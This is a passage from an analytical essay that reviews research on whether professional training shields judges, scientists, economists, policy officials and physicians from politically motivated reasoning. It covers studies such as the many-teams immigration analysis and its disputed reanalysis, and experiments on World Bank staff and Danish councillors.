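The judges behave identically in all three rows. Yet politics would appear to matter four times as much as it does across all disputes to someone looking only at decided cases, and ten times as much to someone looking only at hard cases. Most research on judges and politics concerns the US Supreme Court and the highest state courts, which hear unusually hard cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that trial courts decide more than 80% of cases, and that some studies find politics has a weaker or less consistent influence there.

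Selection can exaggerate how often politics matters, but it can't create disagreement. The 40-point gap in the example is real, and the workers in those cases have as much right to a neutral judge as anyone else. Identity-protective cognition would also have the most opportunity to influence judges in close cases.

Random assignment gives both parties' appointees the same mix of cases at the start, so the gap between them is not due to one group receiving weaker claims. But it doesn't account for disputes that people settled before going to court, and later decisions can undo the balance. A plaintiff who draws an unsympathetic judge may settle, which removes that case from the judge's record. Appeals panels also choose which of their opinions to publish, and Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's data cover only published ones.

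The sentencing study largely avoids the problem of settlement, because a judge still has to sentence a defendant who pleads guilty. Prosecutors influence sentences through the charges they bring, but Cohen and Yang found that prosecutors' decisions could not fully account for the differences between judges.

### Values that the law calls on

The other main objection is that a vote can follow a judge's ideology without being biased, because some legal questions, such as the purpose of antitrust law, inherently involve values. Presidents look for nominees who share their views on such questions. If they choose well, one would expect the two parties' appointees to vote differently even if no judge cares who the litigants are.

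Randomly assigning cases to judges does not resolve this objection. It shows that differences in rulings come from the judges rather than the cases, but not which of the judges' characteristics is responsible, because their legal philosophies and group loyalties are not randomly assigned.

The racial gap in sentencing is harder to defend as a difference in legal philosophy, because a judge who believes in severe punishment should be equally severe with defendants of every race. But a principle that doesn't mention race can still affect races differently. The sentencing guidelines punished crack cocaine much more harshly than powder cocaine, and most defendants in crack cases were Black. A judge who thought this unjust could shorten those sentences once *Booker* allowed it, which would shrink the racial gap in that judge's sentences. This might explain some of the change among Democratic appointees.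 Cohen and Yang caution, in a passage that Essence quotes, that the reasons for the party differences are unknown and that their results can't show whose sentences are "right".

Even if bias explains part of the racial gap, that bias may not be identity-protective cognition. A judge might stereotype Black defendants as dangerous without trying to protect any group's standing. The judge's own race also did not fully explain the party difference, so loyalty to one's own race is not a sufficient explanation.

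### Cases in which the favoured side changes

Researchers can partly answer the objection about values by taking a legal question that arises for both political sides, such as whether the Constitution protects a protest, and checking whether judges favour their own side.

In *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?*, Epstein, Parker and Segal (2018) found signs of both philosophy and political loyalty in Supreme Court votes on free-expression cases from the 1953 to 2014 terms. Liberal justices supported free-speech claims more often overall, as a difference in philosophy would predict. But both liberal and conservative justices were more likely to support a speaker whose message matched their own politics. In an early version of the study, Justice Antonin Scalia supported 65% of claims involving conservative speech and 21% of those involving liberal speech.

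Epstein and colleagues classified speakers as liberal or conservative, and a critic disputed some of their choices. In *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias* (2014), they replied that the critic had examined only about a quarter of their 1,548 coding decisions and had not picked them at random. A more serious difficulty is that real cases differ in more than the speaker's politics. A protest outside a clinic and a leak by a government employee raise different legal questions, and a justice could have a consistent theory that protects one and not the other.

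Religious freedom offers a similar test. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2025), in *Trump's Lower Court Judges and Religion*, studied appeals court votes on claims under the constitutional right to practise one's religion. Klerman summarises their results by the claimant's religion:

| | Votes for Christian or Jewish claimants | Votes for Muslim claimants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump appointees | 54% | 17% | 54 − 17 = 37 |
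| Democratic appointees | 31% | 44% | 44 − 31 = 13 |

The two groups of judges favour different claimants, and the two differences average 25 points. This is roughly equivalent to the identity effect in the 2016 experiment, which was 29 points for the public in the case about water containers. Pooling the claimants would hide most of the effect among judges. Across all religions, Trump appointees voted for the claimant only 12 points more often than Democratic appointees did, according to an ABA Journal report on the study.

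As in the experiment, averaging doesn't remove the effect of a reason that persuades one group more than the other. If more of the Muslim claimants were prisoners, for example, and Trump appointees generally deferred more to prison officials, the same pattern could appear without any group loyalty. The pattern may not be stable either. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler identified fewer than 200 votes on Muslims' claims between 2017 and 2025, too few for a precise estimate. Heise and Sisk (2013) found no link between judges' ideology and their decisions on religious claims from 1996 to 2005, although Muslim claimants did badly in that period too.

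Disputes over electoral maps come closer to a test in which only the party changes, because the legal question stays much the same whichever party drew the map. In a 1995 study cited by Epstein and colleagues, Republican and Democratic judges were each more likely to uphold maps drawn by their own party's legislatures, even after the researcher accounted for the judges' ideology. A general theory about how far courts should interfere with legislatures can't easily explain this pattern, because it would apply equally to both parties' maps.

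These reversals are the best evidence in court records that group loyalty influences judges. They appear in cases with obvious political stakes, unlike the littering and disclosure cases in the 2016 experiment, so judges may well resist group loyalty when they interpret ordinary statutes and give in to it when the law itself is politically contested. But court records can't establish that the influence is unconscious, as identity-protective cognition usually is, because a judge who deliberately helps a political ally casts the same vote as one who sincerely finds the ally's argument stronger.

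## Experiments in which scientists, economists and officials weigh evidence

If training protects lawyers and court judges when they read statutes, other experts may have similar protection in their own fields. Kahan made this conjecture about scientists in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, a draft passage he posted while the 2016 experiment was in press. He suggested that scientists would divide by politics over disputed facts outside their specialty but agree with one another inside it, reasoning that trained pattern recognition works reliably only in an expert's own field.

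Kahan had little direct evidence about scientists. Surveys had found that scientists' politics or cultural outlook predicted their views on contested risks, though much less strongly than among the public. Training could explain the weaker link, but so could the fact that scientists' politics vary less than the public's. Only one of the surveys he cites asked experts about facts in their own field, so the others could not test whether training protects scientists' judgment there.

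He also had a doubt about the conjecture. Training might give scientists a new identity to protect. Those in a field might then agree on a claim, whether or not it was true, because accepting it had become a sign of basic competence and anyone who rejected it would lose status.

### A telepathy experiment rated by believers and sceptics

Kahan's doubt came from an experiment that Jonathan Koehler published in 1993. Koehler wrote to scientists on the mailing lists of parapsychological and sceptical organisations and asked each to evaluate one invented report of a telepathy experiment, in which a "sender" tries to convey an image to a "receiver". The blogger Ersby (2013) writes in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that Koehler contacted 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38%) and about 39 sceptics (30%) responded.

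Some reports found evidence of telepathy and others did not. Their methods were also either good or bad, depending on things like how the experimenters randomised the images and how well they separated the sender from the receiver.

Scientists in both groups rated the experiment more favourably when its result agreed with their beliefs. Kahan describes the effect as much larger among the sceptics, but Ersby notes that the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Only about ten sceptics read each version of the report, so the difference is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased.

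Koehler found the same tendency in graduate students in the sciences. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* reports his conclusion that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical when they disagree.

Some of this scepticism may be reasonable. Suppose a sceptic is almost certain that telepathy is impossible and thinks that one telepathy experiment in five has a hidden flaw, such as sound leaking between the rooms. A flawed experiment gives a positive result 60% of the time, and a sound one gives a positive result 5% of the time by chance. After a positive result, the probability of a hidden flaw is:

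(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

After a negative result, the sceptic's estimate of the probability that the experiment has a hidden flaw is only about 10%. The sceptic has good reason to trust the same procedure less when it appears to detect telepathy. A parapsychologist who is certain that telepathy is real might expect sound experiments to detect it 60% of the time, as often as flawed ones appear to. Their estimate of the probability of a flaw would then stay at 20% whatever the result. On these assumptions, sceptics would show a larger effect than parapsychologists even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

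The sceptic must still give the result its due weight. A positive result has a probability of 60% if telepathy is real and 16% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 3.75. Someone who started at odds of 1:1,000 should move to about 1:267. A sceptic who set the ratio at 1 because of the suspected flaw would be making Carla's mistake in the curfew example.

Koehler found that a study's agreement with scientists' beliefs influenced their general verdicts on it more than their specific, analytical judgments. This is consistent with the scientists suspecting hidden flaws in studies that contradicted their beliefs, but a biased reader might also find a general verdict easier to distort.

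The task was in the parapsychologists' own field, and the sceptics had also put time and energy into the subject. But Koehler had no lay group for comparison, and he varied whether the result fitted people's prior beliefs, so researchers usually treat the experiment as a demonstration of confirmation bias. Kahan replies that these beliefs also defined the two groups. He infers that training may fail to protect scientists whose professional status depends on a particular factual claim. This seems fair for people who campaign for or against telepathy, but most scientists have less at stake in most of the papers they read.

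### Errors that give the expected answer

Scientists can also produce biased findings by checking some results more carefully than others. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants analysed invented data from a trial of a programme that matched lessons to pupils' level. They first saw the results of six real trials of similar programmes, all positive, and more than 87% of the applicants predicted an effect in the same range.

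In the data, 99 stood for a missing test score, as the accompanying notes explained, and anyone who forgot to remove the 99s would get a wrong answer. Ferman and Finamor randomly varied what that wrong answer would be. In one version the programme seemed to help by about 0.15 standard deviations, as the applicants expected, and in the other it seemed to do harm by about 0.16. The correct answer was close to zero in both.

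Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the error when it led to the unexpected result. For example, if 50 in 100 caught it after an expected result, nearly 60 would catch it after an unexpected one.

An individual researcher has good reason to recheck a surprising result, since surprise is often a sign of a mistake. But errors in the expected direction then survive more often, so published findings drift towards what researchers already believed. A larger project, such as the analysis of immigration data by several research teams, has many more places where such an error can go unnoticed.

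The applicants were well trained for this task. About 94% had a master's degree or were studying for one, and 86% had taken a course in econometrics, the statistical methods of economics. Ferman and Finamor limited their main analysis to people who had just shown they could run the required kind of regression. The experiment had no lay comparison group. No political or professional group had a stake in the answer, so the experiment concerns expectations rather than identity, but it suggests how identity could influence competent people. If a researcher's politics affect which results seem surprising, they will also affect which mistakes the researcher finds.

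Evidence about psychologists is more favourable to Kahan's conjecture. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a University of Alabama dissertation, reports that 1,096 psychologists changed their beliefs a good deal, though less than they should have, when several laboratories jointly repeated well-known experiments. Researchers who followed psychologists through four large replication projects also found no evidence that they became more critical of a replication when criticism would have preserved their beliefs. Personal investment in a finding did not seem to make them update less, either. These psychologists were weighing evidence in their own discipline, and their main fault was caution. But the researchers did not set out to test the effect of political identity.

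### The same figures about a skin cream and a minimum wage

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2018) tested officials on a politically divisive question. They surveyed 2,053 World Bank staff and 825 staff of the Department for International Development (DfID), then the British government's aid department. They adapted the experiment in which members of the public had read figures about a skin cream or a gun ban, replacing the gun ban with a minimum wage, which they thought would divide development staff more.

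Everyone saw the same four numbers. In one version, the "action" was raising the local minimum wage, and a place had a "good outcome" if the incomes of its poorest 40% rose.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the action | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 75% |
| Did not take the action | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 84% |

Good outcomes were less common in places that raised the minimum wage, so the correct answer is that the study links a higher minimum wage to falling incomes for the poor. A hasty reader will notice that 223 is much larger than 107 or 75 and give the opposite answer. In another version, the researchers switched the column labels so that the same numbers supported the minimum wage. They also switched the labels in the skin cream problem.

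| Percentage who answered correctly | Skin cream | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Figures showed improvement | 58% | 41% |
| Figures showed deterioration | 72% | 48% |
| Both versions together | 65% | 45% |

The officials did worse than chance on the minimum-wage problem. Banuri and colleagues attribute the 20-point drop to ideology. However, ideology should help some people and hinder others in each version, so its effects should mostly cancel out across the whole group. The minimum-wage problem may also have been harder. It described a decentralisation reform, barriers to migration and mobile capital before giving the figures, while the skin-cream problem described a simple trial.

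The link between participants' own views and their answers is better evidence of bias. Near the end of the survey, participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 ("Incomes should be made more equal") to 10 (larger income differences are needed as incentives). When the figures showed that the minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, each step towards 10 made a correct answer about 1.4 percentage points more likely. When the figures showed the reverse, each step made a correct answer about 1.6 points less likely. Between the two ends of the scale, the gaps were about 13 and 14 points. Views on inequality had no detectable effect on answers about the skin cream.

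The task was within the officials' professional domain, because their job includes turning data into advice. They were also reflective, averaging about 1.75 correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with 1.23 for judges. Participants with an economics degree answered correctly about 7 points more often than others on the two topics combined, but their accuracy fell about as much as others' when the topic changed to the minimum wage. Specialists in poverty did no better than their colleagues. These results count against the idea that training in a domain protects people there, although the researchers do not report whether ideology influenced economists less than everyone else, which would be a more direct test.

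Banuri and colleagues had no lay group, so their experiment cannot show whether officials are more or less biased than the people they serve. The value they measured, preference for equality, is also associated with beliefs about what a minimum wage does. An official who could not work out the table might have guessed from those beliefs without any wish to protect a group. Such a guess would still be a mistake, because the question was what the particular study in the table found.

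### What discussion changed

The survey also tested other biases. In one problem, the staff chose between a safe and a risky treatment for an epidemic. Only 22% chose the risky treatment when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but 65% did when they described equivalent results as deaths. Another problem tested the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent.

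Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussion would help. At an annual retreat for DfID's economists, 81 participants answered the problems alone in the morning. In the afternoon, the researchers paired them at random, and 39 pairs briefly discussed the same problems and answered again. Accuracy on the minimum-wage problem rose by 12%. According to the World Bank's summary of the project, *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases*, discussion also eliminated the sunk-cost bias but did not reduce the influence of wording on the choice of treatment.

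The researchers suspect that discussion helps when people can recognise the correct answer once someone explains it. An economist who has worked out 75% and 84% can show a colleague the division, but no similar demonstration can settle how much risk to take with people's lives. The result therefore suggests that discussion would help panels of debate judges mainly on questions with a checkable answer.

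Even on the minimum wage, the gain looks modest. If each economist had a 50% chance of being right alone, and each pair chose the correct answer whenever either member had it, 75% of the pairs would be right, a gain of 25 points. The participants had also seen the problem that morning, so practice might explain some or all of the improvement. The researchers reported accuracy for everyone together, without showing whether answers depended less on ideology after discussion. Two economists with the same politics could become better at arithmetic overall and still catch more errors in figures they dislike than in figures they like.

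### Danish politicians compared with Danish citizens

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave similar problems to 954 Danish city councillors and, two years later, to a lay comparison group of 1,006 members of the public. Danish councils decide whether public bodies or private companies should provide local services, an issue on which the parties disagree. Participants first answered three questions about this issue. Later in the survey, they read invented figures about parents' satisfaction with two schools, or residents' satisfaction with two suppliers of road maintenance, and chose the better performer.

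In the school problem, one school had 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied parents, and the other had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The second school was better despite its smaller numbers, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%. Some participants read that one school was public and the other private, and the researchers varied which one was better. Others read only about "School A" and "School B".

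Without the labels, between 73% and 77% of the councillors chose correctly, and their views on privatisation made no significant difference. With the labels, their views had a large effect on their answers. The table gives the probability of a correct answer for people with the most extreme views, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. A result is "welcome" if it favours the sector the person prefers.

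| Better performer | Councillors: welcome / unwelcome | Gap | Citizens: welcome / unwelcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% / 56% | 42 | 87% / 40% | 47 |
| Public school | 92% / 42% | 50 | 90% / 25% | 65 |
| Private road supplier | 89% / 38% | 51 | 72% / 42% | 30 |
| Public road supplier | 85% / 61% | 24 | 77% / 63% | 14 |

The gaps average 42 points for councillors and 39 for citizens. Citizens appear more biased about schools and councillors about roads, but Baekgaard and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups at a given strength of opinion. Councillors' opinions were more spread out, however, and about a quarter of them gave the most pro-public answers possible, so a larger share of them may be strongly biased.

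In a further experiment, councillors compared two providers of rehabilitation after surgery or injury, using one, three or five rows of figures. Every row favoured the same provider by a similar margin. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the influence of councillors' opinions, but when the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five. This was mostly because councillors who liked the result became better at recognising it, while those who disliked it hardly changed.

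Baekgaard and colleagues think it unlikely that councillors were using what they already knew about public and private services, because the question asked them to assess the figures provided and because extra evidence should make prior knowledge matter less. The second argument is weaker, since the increase with five rows was statistically significant only when the private provider was better, and a larger table is also harder to read.

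The councillors were experienced in decisions about local services, but few were full-time politicians and nothing suggests that they had special training in statistics. They also belonged to parties, and voters expect politicians to be consistent. Their results are therefore evidence that experience with a subject does not remove bias, but weaker evidence that scientific or professional training does not. The researchers sorted people by their opinions about privatisation, so they tested prior attitudes, which may or may not reflect party loyalty.

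### Economists and the name on a statement

The group an expert identifies with may be a school of thought instead of a political party. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists. They kept each statement's wording the same but randomly attributed it to a mainstream author, a less mainstream author or no one.

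Economists agreed with a statement significantly less when it was attributed to a less mainstream source, even though 82% of them said that people should pay attention only to a statement's content, according to a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

Javdani and Chang found no evidence that economists used the names in an unbiased way, although it can be reasonable to consider who made a claim, because some people have better records than others. Changing or removing the name did not alter how confident economists were in their evaluations. Doing so affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as other economists, although specialists should have less need for a name to judge whether a claim is sound. The effect also differed substantially with economists' political orientation.

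I think the result about specialists matters most of the three here. Economists judging statements in their own area seemed no better protected than colleagues who worked on something else. A defender of Kahan's conjecture could reply that all the participants had trained as economists, so the relevant comparison is with laypeople, whom the experiment did not include. The political differences also have more than one possible explanation. Economists on the left and right may disagree about which authors have been right in the past, and each may use the names in a way that is consistent with that judgment.

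Javdani and Chang came close to an identity-swap design, since they changed only the author's name. But an author's name can be evidence about whether a claim is true, whereas a defendant's view on immigration is not evidence about whether a water container is "debris". So although the experiment shows that economists respond to something they say they should ignore, it cannot fully separate loyalty to the mainstream from trust in it.

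### The missing experiment

Handley, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *The Quality of Evidence Revealing Subtle Gender Biases in Science*, found that men, especially those on university science faculties, were more reluctant than women to accept research showing bias against women in science. Such research could threaten men's standing, but men and women may also start with different beliefs because they experience academic life differently.

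The researchers partly addressed this by reversing the conclusion. They gave 303 members of the general public an abstract that reported either a bias in favour of men or no bias. Women's Agenda's *Men and women biased about studies of STEM gender bias* reports that men and women were biased in opposite directions. The faculty never read the reversed version, so nobody knows whether scientists would have shown the same pattern.

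In *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, Hermer, Irwin and colleagues asked 623 biology researchers to interpret ambiguous graphs and changed only the labels. The labels varied whether biologists would expect the relationship shown and whether it came with a small p-value, a common measure of statistical significance. The study did not test identity-protective cognition, but the same method could do so with labels that made the same graph favour one political side or the other.

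Through 2026, nobody appears to have run an identity-swap experiment on scientists both inside and outside their field, although Kahan called for one. Epidemiologists, for example, could evaluate a study of whether closing schools slows an epidemic, with half of them told that one party had proposed the closures and half told that the other had. They would also evaluate a study of a gun law, with the party varied in the same way, and a sample of the public would evaluate both studies. If Kahan's conjecture is right, the party named should have almost no effect on how epidemiologists evaluate the school study, but should affect their evaluation of the gun study about as much as it affects the public's.

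Kahan also wanted to compare ordinary claims with claims that have become part of a profession's identity. That would be harder to arrange, because if almost everyone in a field accepts such a claim, there may be no opposing group for comparison. Researchers would then have to recruit people from a neighbouring field who understand the methods but have no stake in the answer.

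## Political patterns in experts' own research and practice

Experiments that give experts a finished table or abstract leave out most of a researcher's work. Researchers also choose which data to use, how to measure things and which results to report. Group loyalty could influence any of these choices without causing a visible mistake.

In an invented example, a new tax has no effect on employment, and economists can analyse the data in three equally defensible ways. Each method is as likely to give a positive estimate as a negative one. An economist who hopes for a positive estimate tries one method after another and stops at the first that gives it. If the three results are independent, the chance of finding a positive one is:

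1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

A colleague who hopes for a negative estimate has the same chance of finding one. Both can then publish competent papers with opposite conclusions. The real chance would be lower, though still above 50%, because different methods applied to the same data usually give related results.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for this kind of bias in a project Breznau had helped organise. Its 158 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, worked in 71 teams of up to three. They all used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as housing and unemployment benefits. Each team first reproduced a well-known study that had found no effect in 17 European countries, then extended it however they thought best. Together,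 the teams submitted 1,253 statistical models.

Before starting, the researchers said whether their country should make its immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. Nearly half strongly favoured relaxing them, and only 7.7% clearly favoured making them tougher. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration.

Each model estimated how much public support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were below −7.1 percentage points and a tenth were above 5.2. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 8.5 points (±6) higher than anti-immigration teams'. That difference is as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles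 of all the estimates.

They attributed about two-thirds of this gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes into a single measure
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the net number arriving each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which accounts for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
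- whether to use the 2016 survey as well as earlier ones

To calculate the two-thirds, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all models that used a given combination, then compared the combinations that each kind of team had chosen. This is partly circular, because with 58 combinations and only 71 teams, some combinations probably belonged to a single team, and the average for such a combination is just that team's own result. Borjas and Breznau also picked these five choices from 103 recorded decisions because they accounted for much of the difference between teams, which tends to exaggerate their importance.

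Four or five other participants rated the design of each model from a written description, without knowing its results or who had proposed it. Moderate teams' models scored 0.35 standard deviations above average, anti-immigration teams' 0.03 above and pro-immigration teams' 0.33 below. Most participants favoured looser immigration laws, so the reviewers' politics probably don't explain the pro-immigration teams' low scores. The reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which Borjas and Breznau acknowledge are not necessarily closer to the truth.

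The project's original 2022 article concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Its main analysis compared teams with different politics while holding their methods constant. Borjas and Breznau object that this comparison hides any effect politics has on estimates through researchers' choice of methods.

If the link between researchers' politics and their estimates is real, confirmation bias does not easily explain it. Researchers' views on immigration policy were almost unrelated to whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes (a correlation of −0.08), and these expectations did not significantly predict their estimates. Identity-protective cognition would be a better explanation only if each side clearly had an answer that suited it. Borjas and Breznau treat higher support for social programmes as the answer that favours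 immigration. But a commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for those programmes.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link was a statistical artefact. Their main objection is to the adjustment for discipline, which in effect compares teams with similar disciplinary backgrounds.

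Such an adjustment can reveal a real link that the raw figures hide. In this invented example, pro-immigration teams' estimates are 2 points higher than other teams' within each discipline, but the overall averages are the same because most of the pro-immigration teams work in sociology, where estimates are lower:

| | Pro-immigration teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 20 teams, average −3 | 10 teams, average −5 |
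| Political science | 10 teams, average +3 | 20 teams, average +1 |
| All teams | −1 | −1 |

According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl warn that this pattern is rare and often means the statistical model is wrong, unless researchers have a good theoretical reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau say that disciplines differ in both methods and politics. That is a reason to adjust for discipline, but it does not explain why discipline should hide the link.

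The alleged coding error concerns how teams were categorized by discipline. The regression compares teams with the same mix of disciplines, so a team with a unique mix contributes nothing to the estimated link between politics and results. Borjas and Breznau's categories left four teams without a match. Those teams had produced 80 of the 1,253 estimates, and their results went against the hypothesis of political bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that the four teams counted, the link was no longer statistically significant.

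Auspurg and Brüderl also found no significant link when they used the outcome measure and weights from the original 2022 article. Only three of their 84 models showed a significant positive link, and these were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had found a significant link in 88% of the 883 versions of their own analysis, though they used a looser significance threshold than the usual 5%. Both groups analysed the same data, and the great majority of each group's models supported that group's conclusion. Neither proportion measures the strength of the evidence, because hundreds of models can share the same questionable choice.

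The *Supplementary Materials* to the original article show how the gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams varies with the adjustment:

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 (±6) |
| Lead researcher's discipline, plus skills, experience and team size | 6.8 (±5.5) |
| Published categories, plus the same factors | 8.5 (±6.1) |
| Every combination of disciplines, plus the same factors | 8.0 (±6.3) |

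Without adjustment, all teams stay in the analysis and the interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. The data are therefore compatible with no link and with a link larger than the published one. When Borjas and Breznau used each team's average view instead of sorting teams into three categories, the unadjusted link was about zero.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied the alleged coding error and said their conclusions needed no correction. In a preprint of the reply, they added that their critics had rechecked more than ten studies and found all of them unreliable, which Breznau and Borjas took as a sign of bias. But people tend to recheck studies they already suspect, and the critics' record is irrelevant to what happened to the four teams. The journal, *Science Advances*, does not appear to have corrected or retracted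 the article.

"Error" may be the wrong word, because any regression with narrow categories drops the teams that have no match, and a researcher could have good reasons for choosing such categories. Still, a conclusion about 71 teams that depends on excluding four of them is too fragile to be good evidence of political bias.

The raw figures are weak evidence too. About 12% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were both strongly negative and statistically significant, compared with 3% of the pro-immigration teams'. But the anti-immigration teams ran only 134 models, so 12% is about 16 models. One or two teams could have submitted all of them, since the busiest tenth of teams submitted at least 36 each.

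A comparison with only nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a moderate bias, so the dispute does not show that the researchers were unbiased either. Two experiments on peer review that Borjas and Breznau cite provide firmer evidence that politics can affect researchers' standards. Left-leaning psychologists and a sample of Norwegian researchers rated the same study design more highly when the study's conclusion suited the political left.

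### Economists' politics and their estimates

Published papers offer a larger sample than one project, but researchers choose their own questions for them. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) examined whether economists' academic writing predicts their politics and whether their politics predicts their results.

Jelveh and colleagues identified the politics of 2,471 economists from campaign donations and petitions. The two sources never conflicted for the 238 economists who had both donated and signed petitions. The researchers then trained a program on the phrases in these economists' papers and tested it on economists whose papers it had not seen. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist at random, the best version ranked the right-leaning one as more conservative 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

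Some of this accuracy comes from economists' choice of subject, which is not a bias in weighing evidence. Left-leaning economists wrote more about food stamps and health insurance, and right-leaning economists more about stock returns. But the program could also predict politics within a field. In papers on education, left-leaning economists wrote more about affirmative action and Head Start, an American preschool programme, and right-leaning economists more about human capital and cognitive skill. "Transaction cost" was the most right-leaning two-word phrase in papers on labour discrimination but the most left-leaning one in papers on macroeconomic policy.

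Jelveh and colleagues also used the program to predict other economists' politics, then compared the predictions with those economists' published estimates on several topics, including the minimum wage, job training and the gender pay gap. The estimates tended to support policies that matched the economists' predicted politics.

Their main example is the tax rate on top incomes, which depends on how much less income people report when taxes rise. One standard formula for the rate that raises the most revenue is:

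top tax rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here *a* describes how top incomes are distributed, and *e* is the percentage by which top earners' reported income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. With *a* at 1.5, a common value for the United States, an *e* of 0.2 gives a top tax rate of 77% and an *e* of 0.44 gives 60%. Jelveh and colleagues found a difference of this size, from 77% to 60%, between estimates by the most left-wing and the most right-wing economists. Most pairs of economists would differ by less.

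Comparing economists who estimated the same quantity rules out choice of topic as an explanation, but not choice of method. Two economists might study different countries or decades, or use techniques they learned at different universities. Economists' findings could also shape their politics. An economist who repeatedly finds that high taxes discourage work might reasonably become more conservative as a result. The program's scores could also partly reflect economists' findings, since someone who often finds that minimum wages destroy jobs will write a lot about job losses. Jelveh and colleagues say they cannot establish what causes the correlation.

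Differing values are a weaker excuse for disagreeing about *e* than for disagreeing about policy. Jelveh and colleagues cite a 1998 survey that found a strong link between economists' values and their policy positions, which alone isn't evidence of bias. But *e* is a fact about how people behave, so caring about equality is no reason to estimate it lower. At most, values might properly influence which mistakes a researcher takes most care to avoid.

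Comparisons between left-leaning and right-leaning experts also cannot detect a bias that nearly everyone in a field shares. Jelveh and colleagues chose economics partly because it has more Republicans than other social sciences. In California, researchers counted 2.8 registered Democrats for every Republican in economics and 44 in sociology. If sociologists share a political bias, too few may disagree with the majority for researchers to measure it.

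### How physicians advise patients on politicised issues

Studies of physicians can test whether expertise protects less against identity-protective cognition when a professional task has moral content. Hersh and Goldenberg (2016) used voter registration records from 29 states to find primary care physicians registered as Democrats or Republicans. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they invited 1,529 physicians and 306 (20%) took part. Infectious Disease News (2016) reports a final sample of just over 230.

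The physicians read nine short descriptions of patients, then rated how serious each patient's problem was and how likely they themselves would be to respond in various ways. Three descriptions involved especially politicised issues: one patient used marijuana, one had had several abortions and one kept guns in a home with small children. The others covered problems such as smoking, alcohol abuse, depression, obesity and riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

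Democratic and Republican physicians differed substantially on the three politicised issues but not on the others. The Associated Press (2016) reported that Republicans were 64% more likely than Democrats to say they would discuss the legal risks of marijuana, and 47% more likely to say they would urge the patient to cut down. Democrats were 66% more likely to say they would urge parents not to keep guns at home. These are relative differences, so the 64% figure could mean that 16% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats would discuss the legal risks, or 82% and 50%.

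A difference in temperament is an unlikely explanation for the results. If Republican physicians were simply stricter about unhealthy habits, they should also have been stricter in the less politicised cases of alcohol and tobacco. Differences between the physicians' patients don't easily explain the results either, because Hersh and Goldenberg deliberately included many Democrats and Republicans who worked in the same practices.

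The results count against the idea that training protects experts throughout their own field, since advising patients about health risks is a routine part of primary care. They also resemble Miller's finding that trial judges' beliefs about gender predicted their rulings in custody cases. However, physicians have well-established advice to follow on smoking and depression, and much less agreed guidance on what, if anything, to say to a healthy patient about past abortions. They might rely on their personal views whenever guidance is thin, whether or not the issue is political. Adding a description of a patient with a non-political problem and no agreed treatment would help to test this.

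Like the judges' risk ratings in the 2016 experiment, the physicians' ratings combine facts with values, and some physicians may care more than others about parents' freedom to own a gun. But presenting their own values as medical advice would still be a problem, because parents should decide for themselves how much that freedom matters.

The sample was small, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate its size. Hersh told Infectious Disease News that the researchers were "a bit surprised how strong the results were". The study also recorded what physicians said they would do, not how they treated patients. Hersh told the Associated Press it was a first step towards studying the effect on patients.

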